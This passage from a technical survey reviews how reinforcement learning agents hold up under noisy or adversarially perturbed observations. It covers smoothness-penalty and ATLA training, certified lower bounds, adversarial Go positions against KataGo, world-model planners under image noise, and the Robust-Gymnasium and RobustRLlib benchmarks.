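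Random errors partly cancel, and a simple case shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an action depends on $n$ readings, each with the same influence $w$. An adversary that shifts every reading by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the action by $nw\epsilon$. If the errors are independent and uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, each has a standard deviation of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, and the change in the action has a standard deviation of $w\epsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. The ratio is

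$$\frac{nw\epsilon}{w\epsilon\sqrt{n/3}} = \sqrt{3n}.$$

Ant has 111 readings, so the worst-case shift is about 18 times the typical random shift. With 6,000 pixels, the ratio is about 134. Real networks are not this simple, but the calculation shows why the gap tends to grow with the number of inputs.

### Training for the worst case

Attacking a policy during training to teach it to cope can fail badly as a defence. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that when they attacked a Walker2d policy in half of its training steps, its return without any attack fell from 4,620 to −11.

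Their alternative adds a smoothness penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$D$ measures how different two sets of action probabilities are. For each state the policy visits, the algorithm looks for the allowed false state that changes the action probabilities most, then adjusts the network to make that change smaller. The size of that change also appears in the limit on lost return.

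On a simulated humanoid with 376 readings, the strongest attack cut the ordinary policy's return from 5,271 to 884. A policy trained with the penalty earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. In the Atari game Pong, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level in 255 lowered an ordinary policy's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, while a policy trained with the penalty still scored 21.

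A smooth network does not always protect the agent. In the 2021 paper's grid world example, the policy is an exact table, so there is no neural network to exploit. The adversary still sends the agent into a trap repeatedly by reporting a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. With that adversary held fixed, the problem became a POMDP, and SARSOP found a policy with memory that earned an almost perfect return.

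They therefore combined memory with a training method called ATLA, which alternately trains the adversary against the current policy and the policy against the current adversary. For each method they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness. "Worst" is the lowest average return under any of their attacks.

| Training | Ant, clean | Ant, worst | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, worst |
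|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Memory only | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did not help much, presumably because training did not reward using it against false readings. The penalty alone reduced the clean return by a quarter on Ant and by about half on HalfCheetah. The full combination was the most robust on both tasks, and reduced the clean return by 6% on Ant and 13% on HalfCheetah. It lowered the clean return by 14% on Walker2d and did not lower it on Hopper.

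Even the combined method appeared robust partly because it had been tested only against the attacks available at the time. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method's return on Ant falls from 3,765 to 220 under PA-AD. A worst-case test gives the lowest return found so far, and the true worst case could be lower.

### Defences that do more harm than the perturbation

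Some defences clean up a policy's observations without changing the policy itself. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) compared several of them in *RoAd-RL*, a software library and benchmark released in June 2026. They trained policies with three algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a motorway (Highway). They combined these six policies with four attack settings, including no attack, and eight defence settings, including no defence, for a total of 192 combinations with 600 episodes each.

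Their score averages the return over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.05 and divides it by the return without perturbations or defenses, so a score of 1 means no loss. The table shows results under PGD. Averaging replaces each observation with the mean of the last three. Squeezing rounds readings to 16 levels, clipping limits unusual values, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked normal.

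| Policy | No defence | Averaging | Squeezing | Clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

On LunarLander, clipping and the detector did far more harm than the attack. A descending spacecraft's readings change quickly, so these defences probably treated normal flight as tampering. When the detector raises a false alarm, the policy has to steer using an old observation.

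Averaging was the most successful defence on LunarLander, where it recovered about 40% of the return that SAC had lost. On Highway, it nearly halved the score of a SAC policy that the attack had not harmed, although Mohan and colleagues describe its performance as consistently strong in their summary. One likely reason for the drop is that averaging makes the policy act on outdated positions. If a car moves at constant speed, the average of its last three positions is where it was one step ago.

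The software also computes each perturbation from the policy alone and applies the defence afterwards, so the attacks were not tailored to the defences. An attack designed to survive averaging, for example by pushing in the same direction for several steps, might do much more harm.

PPO's scores are poor evidence of how robust it is. Its LunarLander policy was so weak that noise sometimes improved it. Its Highway policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence in the results, as would a policy that hardly reacts to its observations. Each of the six policies appears to come from a single training run, so another run could give a different ranking.

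### Guaranteed lower limits

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the limit can push a score below a certain value. The simplest kind covers one action at a time. Zhang and colleagues computed how far a network's outputs could move under any allowed change to the image, and counted the actions that no such change could alter. With the smoothness penalty, they could certify every action in Pong, 98% in BankHeist and 48% in RoadRunner.

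In Pong, the certificate also guarantees the return, because an adversary that cannot change any action cannot change the outcome. In RoadRunner, one changed action can lead to situations with no computed certificate. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues thought a certified return was impossible for most tasks.

Later methods achieved it by changing the policy. They add normally distributed noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every observation the policy receives, a technique called randomised smoothing. An adversary that shifts an observation by much less than $\sigma$ barely changes the distribution of noisy observations, so it cannot change the distribution of outcomes much either.

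Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review these methods in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. One result they describe, by Kumar and colleagues in 2021, shows that the worst adversary can do no better than spend its whole allowance on a single number at the first step. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability $p$ without an adversary, its success probability under attack is then at least

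$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if $p$ is 90%, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the guarantee is $\Phi(1.28 - 0.5)$, or 78%. If $\epsilon$ is 0.4, it falls to 24%.

Here $\epsilon$ limits the whole episode's perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The attacks on Ant could change each of 111 readings by 0.15 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, that adds up to

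$$0.15 \times \sqrt{111 \times 1{,}000} \approx 50,$$

which is 500 times the allowance in the 78% example. Certifying against such an attack would require so much added noise that the policy could hardly function. The guarantees are real, but they cover much smaller perturbations than the usual tests.

Li and colleagues tried to raise the certified return by training policies to avoid risk. Their objective is roughly the average return minus a multiple of its variance. Some risk aversion generally improved the guarantee, particularly for larger perturbations, but too much made the policy so cautious that the guarantee fell again.

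### Whether sensor noise calls for worst-case methods

One argument for worst-case methods is that defences that hold against current attacks often fail against new ones, as the Ant results show. Li and colleagues argue that only a proven lower limit on performance can end this cycle of attack and defence. Such a limit also requires no model of the noise beyond its maximum size. This is an advantage because the near-optimal odour-seeking agent did badly when its noise model was wrong.

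Liu and colleagues object that the worst case is rare even when someone is attacking the policy, because the attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors and the best attack is hard to learn. Training for the worst case can also lower performance when the attack is weak or absent. The objection is stronger for ordinary noise, which isn't chosen to harm the policy.

The evidence on wasted performance is mixed. In the 2021 tests with random noise, the ordinary HalfCheetah policy had a return of 5,486, while the one trained with the smoothness penalty had a return of only 3,619. The ordinary policy was also slightly better on Ant. But the penalty raised the return from 2,101 to 2,710 on Hopper and from 3,007 to 4,867 on Walker2d.

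Two papers report different results for the same method, a version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, report that random perturbations cut its HalfCheetah return from 6,289 to 3,414. They conclude that such training protects only against the attack it used. Liu and colleagues report a return of 6,215 under random perturbations with the same limit. Until someone explains the difference, the lower figure is weak evidence against adversarial training.

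I think the objection is right about independent noise, but it goes too far if it covers all sensor errors. A badly mounted camera shifts many readings together, and the shift can by chance be in a harmful direction for the whole episode. A more realistic worst-case test would search only among errors that the sensor can produce, such as one constant offset per episode. Most worst-case tests also allow only small errors, which excludes some of the most dangerous faults. For example, a guarantee against errors of 0.15 per reading does not cover a car that disappears from the object list.

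Belaire and colleagues propose a compromise based on regret, which they define as the return the policy would get if its observation were true, minus the return it gets when an adversary has altered it. Minimising the largest possible regret directly is too difficult, so they add up a simpler quantity at each step:

$$R(z, a) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s, a)$$

The regret of action $a$ is its reward if the observation $z$ is correct, minus its lowest reward in any nearby state $s$ that could have produced $z$. Suppose overtaking earns 1 point if the reported gap is correct but −10 if the gap is slightly smaller, while staying behind earns 0.5 either way. Overtaking then has a regret of 11, and staying behind has a regret of 0. A policy trained to keep regret low stays farther from other cars, so a small position error matters less.

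In a simulated motorway task, an adversary that slightly shifted nearby cars cut an ordinary DQN policy's score from 24.9 to 3.7, while one regret-based policy fell only from 24.9 to 22.7. In another test, keeping actions stable did not protect the score. Only 5% of attempted attacks on RADIAL, a method that penalises changes in action, changed its action, but its score fell from about 22 to 4.2. For one of the regret-based policies, 60% of the attempts changed the action, and it still scored 20.1. Regret-based training can still lower performance when there is no attack. On HalfCheetah, the regret-based version of PPO scored 4,426, compared with 5,566 for ordinary PPO.

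*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) takes a similar approach but adds a belief about the true state, so the policy's caution depends on what its observations suggest about the adversary.

Liu and colleagues train several policies, each suited to different attacks, and choose between them during use according to the returns they earn, so they don't have to choose one level of caution in advance. With five policies, the method scored 6,319 on Walker2d without an attack and 5,803 under PA-AD. The earlier method that did best under PA-AD scored 4,156 without an attack and 2,722 under PA-AD.

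Choosing between the policies takes many episodes. Their theory guarantees that the average shortfall from the best of $K$ policies, as a share of the maximum return, is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{T}}$$

after $T$ episodes. For five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20%. In the experiments, the method found the best policy within 800 episodes, which is practical for a robot that repeats a short task all day. A car that meets a new kind of sensor fault once cannot rely on it.

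## Whether planning ahead protects against bad inputs

Planning ahead might let a program catch a mistake caused by a misleading input, because the program works out what would follow from an action before taking it. A policy that reacts directly to the input can't make this check. Go programs are useful for testing this idea because a tester can turn the planning off and run the same network without it.

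### How tree search uses a network

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, plays Go by combining a neural network with tree search, and the open-source program KataGo works in much the same way. For any position, the network gives each move a probability, which is higher for moves that look better, and estimates the chance of winning. The search then uses the network repeatedly:

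1. From the current position, the search follows promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The search adds the result to the average value of each move that led there.

One pass through these steps is a simulation. After a fixed number of simulations, the program usually plays the move it explored most. In step 1, the search picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

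$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of simulations so far, $n(a)$ is the number that tried this move, and $c$ is a constant.

Search can correct a misled network in two ways. If the network rates a losing move highly, examining the opponent's replies lowers the move's average value, and the search shifts to other moves. If the network rates a good move too low, the second term for that move keeps growing until the search tries it.

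The second correction can be slow. Suppose the network gives a losing move a probability of 60% and the only winning move 0.1%. If the search has tried only the losing move and both moves have the same estimated value, it will switch to the winning move after about 600 simulations, when $0.001\sqrt{N}$ first exceeds $0.6\sqrt{N}/(1+N)$.

The first correction works only if the network evaluates later positions more accurately than the current one. A stone that causes an error in the current evaluation will usually still be on the board several moves later. The later evaluations may therefore have similar errors, so averaging them would remove little of the error, just as averaging a sensor's readings doesn't remove a constant offset.

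### Meaningless stones on a Go board

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones to positions from recorded games, in places where they should make no difference, such as deep inside the opponent's secure territory, where a stone usually can't be saved.

They had to make sure that the right move stayed the same. As a judge, they used KataGo with 800 simulations per position, which is much stronger than the programs under test. They counted an altered board as a mistake by the tested program only if it met all of these conditions:

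- The same player was to move, and the judge's estimate of the winning chance changed by at most 10 percentage points.
- Each added stone was worth no more than passing, again to within 10 points.
- The program's original move was good on both boards.
- Its new move was bad on both boards, costing at least 50 points of winning chance.

The same stones could fool the judge too, so they made it consider the original best move on the altered board.

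Three amateur players then checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and on the rest after longer discussion. When told the original move, they could see in every example where the network had played without search that the new move was wrong. When the program had used search, they could confirm only 70% of the mistakes, because it avoided the most obvious blunders.

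Each game had about 600,000 altered boards on average, too many for the judge to examine. Lan and colleagues therefore ran the tested program first and called the judge only if the program's answer had changed enough to matter, which ruled out more than 99% of the boards. They also worked backwards from the end of each game, because a move that gains something late would usually have gained something earlier too, so they did not have to check it again for earlier positions.

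### The effect of more search

The table shows the share of 19 games in which the method found at least one altered board that caused KataGo to make an error. The games came from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, playing against itself. With one simulation, KataGo uses only its network. An evaluation counts as wrong if the estimated winning chance is off by at least 50 percentage points.

| Simulations | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two stones | Wrong evaluation, one stone | Wrong evaluation, up to two stones |
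|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

A search of 50 simulations did not protect KataGo's choice of move. A single stone caused a wrong move in only 4 of the 19 games, but two stones caused one in 13.

A game counted toward these percentages if the method found even one bad board, and it tried many boards per game, so the percentages do not mean that random meaningless stones usually fool KataGo. When looking for wrong moves with up to two stones, the method ran KataGo on about 18,000 boards per game without search and about 90,000 with 50 simulations. Search therefore made harmful boards rarer and also reduced the number of games that had any.

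KataGo often runs with far more than 50 simulations, and the table does not include results for those larger searches. The judge got these positions right with 800 simulations, but it had a hint, and the method excluded any board the judge got wrong.

Adding a stone changes the state of the game, and the program receives the altered board correctly, so this is different from sensor noise. The test shows that irrelevant details can mislead a network and that search may not correct the mistake, even when it starts from the true position and has the exact rules. If a robot's camera missed a stone, the search would start from the wrong position, and more simulations would only improve the choice of move for that position.

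### Repairing the weaknesses

Lan and colleagues noticed that the networks relied too heavily on which move came last. They averaged the network's move probabilities over the real order of moves and an order that ended with an earlier move. Without any search, this lowered the share of games with a wrong move from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with up to two. Correcting how the network used its input helped more than running 25 simulations of search, but the difference was only a few games.

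Other researchers trained an opponent to steer whole games towards positions that KataGo misjudges, typically ones with a ring-shaped group of stones. These positions are legal, and KataGo observes them perfectly. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this gradually made KataGo immune to the original opponent. After about 1,155 GPU-days of further training, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against a retrained KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. It won 7 of 40 games (17.5%) when KataGo searched 100,000 positions per move, so more search helped a lot but did not remove the weakness.

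*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this training. A new opponent won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A human expert could also reproduce the attacks. The training improved KataGo's play on the examples it contained but did not fix the underlying weakness, much as training robots on corrupted inputs often helps only with the types of corruption used.

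Search can also hide faults in the network. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) identified failures in AlphaZero's networks that search hid, and proposed a training method that makes the network's move probabilities and evaluations more consistent with each other. Testing the network both with and without search would reveal such faults before the program is run with less computing time.

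### Memory, prediction and search

A Go program is given the rules of the game, but a robot has to learn how its actions change what it observes. A world model is a network that learns to predict these changes. When a robot with a world model copes well with noise, three different abilities could explain why.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a doorway when its camera goes dark. Using **memory**, the robot can recall that the doorway was 2 m ahead. Using **prediction**, it can work out that the doorway should be 1 m ahead after four steps of 25 cm. Using **search**, it can compare possible next actions, such as continuing or stopping, by their predicted results. The odour-seeking agents' belief maps are an explicit form of memory, while most learned policies store past readings in the internal state of a recurrent network, which carries over from one step to the next.

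DreamerV3 is a widely used reinforcement learning system with a recurrent world model that learns to predict future observations and rewards. Its policy is trained on sequences generated by this model, but the trained policy picks each action directly, so DreamerV3's robustness cannot come from searching when it acts.

### DreamerV3 with failing sensors

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos et al., 2024) compared DreamerV3 with three algorithms that have no world model: PPO, PPO with a recurrent memory, and TD3. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre maze within 50 steps without hitting anything.

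The sensors failed inside a square zone that appeared at a random place in each episode. In the camera tests, every image taken in the zone was black. In the tests with a laser scanner (lidar), each distance reading in the zone had Gaussian noise, with errors of up to 5 m. The zones were 3, 5 or 7 m wide, so the largest could cover about half the maze.

The table shows the percentage success rates for the camera tests, in which the goal was always at the centre of the maze. "Failures" means a 3 m zone.

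| Algorithm | Trained and tested without failures | Trained with failures, tested without | Trained and tested with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 80.6 |
| TD3 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 73.2 |
| PPO with memory | 82.2 | 72.4 | 58.6 |
| PPO | 71.6 | 71.0 | 69.2 |

DreamerV3 had the highest score in every column, but this is weak evidence that its world model helped it through the blackouts. Without failure training, its success in the 3 m zone fell to 73.2%, and TD3's fell to 68.4%. DreamerV3 kept 81% of its clean score and TD3 kept 77%, a small gap given that DreamerV3's score had a standard error of 6.8 points. After failure training, plain PPO kept the largest share of its clean score, 97%, although it has no memory or world model.

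DreamerV3 was also the only algorithm that learned to find a randomly placed goal using a camera within 500,000 training steps. Its main advantage may be that it learns the task faster, not that it predicts what a failed camera would have shown.

Comparing PPO with and without recurrent memory is the cleanest test of memory. The recurrent version did better when the camera always worked, but after failure training it did about 11 points worse in the 3 m zone. Wisniewski and colleagues found this surprising, because memory should help when the current image is black. The recurrent version may have trained badly, since it never learned the lidar task at any of the learning rates they tried. Adding memory to a policy does not guarantee that the policy learns to use it.

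Training with failures lowered the clean score of every algorithm, by as little as 0.6 points for PPO and up to 9.8 points for PPO with memory. The drops were larger with lidar, where TD3 fell from 87.2% to 69.6% and PPO from 83.0% to 68.0%. The training did raise PPO's success in the 7 m noise zone from 35.2% to 54.0%, but it made TD3 worse at every zone size.

PPO's gain came from taking more risks. In one set of 100 lidar episodes with the 7 m zone, the PPO policy trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time in the other 50. After training with noise, it reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times. The reward encouraged this, because 50 steps at −1/50 each add up to −1, the same as the penalty for a crash, so a robot with unreliable sensors gained nothing by stopping.

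The camera policies behaved similarly. In a test without obstacles, a 3 m blackout zone surrounded the goal. PPO trained without failures stopped when the image went black and reached the goal 5 times in 100. After training with failures, it drove in circles and ran into the goal about 70 times in 100. DreamerV3 succeeded 87 times, but Wisniewski and colleagues traced only PPO's paths, so it is unclear whether DreamerV3 remembered where the goal was or just wandered more effectively.

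### Whether the search or the scoring failed

Other world-model systems do search before they act. They receive a picture of the goal and look for a sequence of actions whose predicted result resembles it. A common method, the cross-entropy method (CEM), tries a few hundred random sequences, keeps the best, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats. With 300 sequences per round, it scores 9,000 sequences in 30 rounds.

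If such a planner fails, either it never tried a good sequence or it tried one and preferred a bad one. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguish the two cases with tasks whose solution they already know, mostly from a recorded demonstration. They have the planner score that solution with its own cost function $c$, where a lower cost means a closer predicted match to the goal. The failure is a search failure if

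$$c(\text{known solution}) < \min_{a \in \mathcal{C}} c(a)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of sequences the planner tried. The planner would then have preferred the solution if it had found it. Otherwise, the failure is a scoring failure. In one task of pushing a T-shaped block, for instance, the known solution had a cost of 0.091 and the best recorded sequence had 0.33, so the search was at fault.

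| Simulated task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block) | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall (going through a door) | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot arm) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (kitchen robot) | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

On Metaworld, the cost function separated successes from failures well when Jia and colleagues applied it to what actually happened, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.54 when they applied it to the model's predictions. The cost function was therefore sound, but the planner was using inaccurate predictions to compare its options.

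A larger search can make this worse, because it has more chances to find a sequence whose value the model overestimates. Suppose all the sequences are equally bad, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model will overestimate the best-looking of 10 sequences by about $1.5\sigma$ on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about $3.2\sigma$. An error that is the same for every sequence does no harm, because it doesn't change their ranking.

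The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Searching four times as many sequences raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

On Metaworld, averaging demonstrations worked better than having a world model choose one. The average of the 30 most relevant demonstrations succeeded in 127 of 168 new tasks, while the world model's choice from the same 30 succeeded in 84 or 87, depending on the model. But Jia and colleagues used the hand's target position to select the demonstrations, and without it the average succeeded in only 13 tasks.

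Jia and colleagues made the predictions worse by storing the prediction network's weights with fewer bits. They left the image encoder unchanged, and none of the main experiments added noise to the images. On PushT, scoring failures rose from 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. Image noise could have a similar effect, since it also makes predictions less accurate. But every candidate sequence starts from the same noisy image, so part of the resulting error may be common to all of them and do no harm.

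### World-model planners with altered images

Several recent studies have measured how altered images affect these planners. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) added visual noise to four tasks. LeWM, a planner that predicts one step at a time, succeeded in 67% of attempts on average. The paper's own model, which predicts the whole trajectory at once, succeeded in 86%.

In *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), five changes to the appearance of a maze lowered DINO-WM's success by 21.5% on average, relative to its clean score of 80%. Training the same model on randomly varied images reduced the loss to 7.8%. A new model that compresses the image features much further lost nothing on average. In these tests, changing how the model represents images restored most or all of the lost performance without a better search.

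In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) mostly changed the scene rather than the sensor. On PushT, a new background colour cut LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 6% and DINO-WM's from 20% to 10%. They also covered parts of the image with distracting squares. The planners tolerated a few, but their success rates fell quickly as more were added.

Maes and colleagues also found that a model's average prediction error was a poor guide to whether its plan would succeed, so tests that measure only predictions are weaker evidence of how well a model plans. For example, *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise lowered the quality of predicted images by 2.5% for its model and 4.8% for DINO-WM on a lifting task, but this does not show which model would lift more objects under noise.

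Unfamiliar objects in view can also spoil the predictions for familiar ones. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) reduces this problem by removing the unfamiliar objects from the image before the model predicts. It then puts them back into the predicted images, because the robot could hit them and the planner has to take them into account.

The way a planner runs during the test also affects the results. *PhiJEPA* (2026) covers parts of the starting image, keeps the goal image clean and carries out a single plan without taking new images. This isolates the effect of one bad observation, but it is not a closed-loop test.

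A success rate alone does not show whether noise caused the search or the scoring to fail. A tester could find out by running each task with a clean and a noisy starting image and having the planner score the known solution both times. If noise mainly causes scoring failures, a larger search is unlikely to help, and the effort should go into the image encoder or the world model.

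## Twenty algorithms under one set of disturbances

The results so far come from separate studies, each with its own tasks, noise and scores. They show how particular policies respond to particular faults, but not which training method produces the most robust policies overall. Two projects, Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib, have tried to make that comparison possible by standardising the disturbances, which are any changes a tester makes to the observations, actions, physics or reward.

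### Why separate results could not be compared

Researchers who proposed a new robust algorithm usually tested it on a few tasks they chose themselves. Gu and colleagues list papers that used five, eight and nine tasks, and one that tested only box packing. They warn that such tests can be narrow or overfitted to the new algorithm. Mohan and colleagues describe the same problem in research on attacks, where studies differ in attack settings, perturbation limits and metrics.

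Observation noise of "0.10" can mean different amounts of noise in different papers. In one paper, 0.10 might be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. In another, the noise might be uniform between −0.10 and 0.10, which gives a standard deviation of only 0.10/√3, or about 0.058. In a third, 0.10 might mean a tenth of each reading's usual spread, so the standard deviation would be 0.2 m/s for a speed that typically varies by 2 m/s, but 0.01 radians for an angle that typically varies by 0.1 radians.

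*RRLS* (2024), an early attempt at a common test, offered six simulated control tasks with set ranges of environmental conditions. It did not cover changes in the sensors.

### Robust-Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues' Robust-Gymnasium (2025) sorts its tasks into eleven groups, from simple mazes to a humanoid robot. The tester picks a task and chooses whether to disturb the observations, the actions or the environment. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, or it can change the robot's body or its surroundings. The tester also decides when the disturbance occurs, such as at every step or every 50 steps, and whether it is present during training or only afterwards.

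On the simulated robot Ant, disturbing the observations every 50 steps lowered PPO's return clearly more than disturbing them every 100 steps. In another test, a language model received the robot's state and reward and made up false readings, which did more harm than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise in that range is always positive, so it amounts to a constant offset of 0.5 plus random variation.

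Robust-Gymnasium standardised the tasks and disturbances, but its first results do not rank robust algorithms. Gu and colleagues tested only four, not all on the same tasks. They tested one under changes in gravity, wind and body shape, and the other three under changes to a door or an object to be lifted. ATLA was one of those three, so it was not tested against the false observations it was designed to handle.

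### How RobustRLlib specifies a disturbance

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, collects the algorithms in one software library. It describes every disturbance with the same seven fields. The table lists these fields for random noise on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 readings.

| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the disturbance enters | Observation |
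| Factor | The quantity it changes | All 11 readings |
| Mode | How the tester constructs it | Random, Gaussian |
| Magnitude | Its size | Standard deviation of 0.10 |
| Resampling rule | When to draw a new value | Every step |
| Schedule (optional) | How its severity changes over time | None |
| Seed | The random numbers to use | 7 |

Changing one field can produce a very different test. If the resampling rule is "every episode", the noise in the example becomes a constant offset. A schedule could make the noise grow steadily, as it would if a lens were getting dirtier.

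The main comparison covers 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 robust. Eight are "online" algorithms, which learn by acting in a simulator, and 12 are "offline" algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The comparison tests each group under 110 disturbances across six tasks. On the walking and running tasks, for instance, gravity differs from normal by 10% at Q1, the mildest of the four severity levels, and by 40% at Q4, the harshest.

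Every algorithm has five trained policies, and each runs for 20 episodes per disturbance. That gives 100 episodes per algorithm and disturbance, or 220,000 in total, not counting clean episodes.

### The normalised score

Returns on different tasks have different scales, and some are negative. Chen and colleagues convert each average return $\bar{R}$ into a score:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

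$R_{\min}$ is usually the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ that of a good one. Both are fixed for each task and shared by all algorithms. On Pusher, a task of pushing an object to a goal, they are −146.2 and −23.97. A policy with a return of −60 therefore scores

$$100 \times \frac{-60 + 146.2}{-23.97 + 146.2} = 70.5.$$

The score can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

Comparing each policy only with its own clean score can make a weak policy look better than a strong one. In Mohan and colleagues' spacecraft-landing test, PPO scored 1.43 relative to its clean score under the same attack that cut SAC to 0.59. But PPO's best average reward in training was only 122.5, compared with 286 for SAC. Fixed reference points prevent this error because PPO's score would also reflect its poor clean performance.

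However, the upper reference point means different things on different tasks. It is an expert's return on Hopper, the highest possible reward on a reaching task, and one algorithm's clean result in one of the two mazes. In that maze, reaching one more goal per 300 steps adds 30 points, while one more goal in the other maze adds only 19.

### What the robust methods gained

The robust algorithms scored higher than the standard ones on average at all four levels. Their lead was 10.3 points at Q1 and 5.1 at Q4, and the scores of both groups fell as the disturbances grew.

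The 220 disturbances behind these figures change gravity, friction, wind, the robot's body, the strength of its motors or the actions it carries out. None of them is observation noise, so the lead is evidence about changed physics and faulty movements and has little bearing on noisy sensors.

The robust algorithms' lead shrank because they lost 5.2 more points than the standard ones between Q1 and Q4. They had more points to lose, but the pattern suggests that part of their advantage is simply better performance in mild conditions. One robust method, DR-SAC, varies the physics at random during training. On the walking and running tasks, it trained with gravity up to 10% above or below normal, so the Q1 gravity tests are exactly at the edge of its training range.

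Another part of the robust methods' lead comes from the algorithms they build on. Chen and colleagues calculated the gain both against the average of all six standard algorithms and against the algorithm that each method modifies.

| Type of robust method | Gain over the average standard algorithm | Gain over its own starting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
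| Online, changes the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generates future events with a model | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The last row is the cleanest comparison because all three of its methods modify the same algorithm, IQL. Of their 9.8-point gain, 7.3 points come from IQL being better than the average standard algorithm. The remaining 2.5 points could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 4.9. The right-hand column is less reliable for the other offline methods because only one method in each of those rows had a matching starting algorithm.

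The online methods improve more convincingly on their starting algorithms, but some of them also trained for longer. ATLA and an extended version, ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA tests had it too, which makes the results comparable with the older ones. However, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra training.

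### Which method led under observation disturbances

In a separate comparison on Hopper, Chen and colleagues tested both the online and the offline algorithms under 22 settings, five of which do disturb the observations. Three of these add random noise, and two add small adversarial perturbations with limits of 0.02 and 0.05.

ATLA-SA-PPO, which is ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty, led under these five disturbances. It also led when the actions were disturbed, which it was not designed for. DR-SAC, designed for changed physics, led under both changed physics and delays. The leading offline algorithms varied with the source of the disturbance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it does best. It is still a partial guide, since the two online leaders did come first on their intended disturbances.

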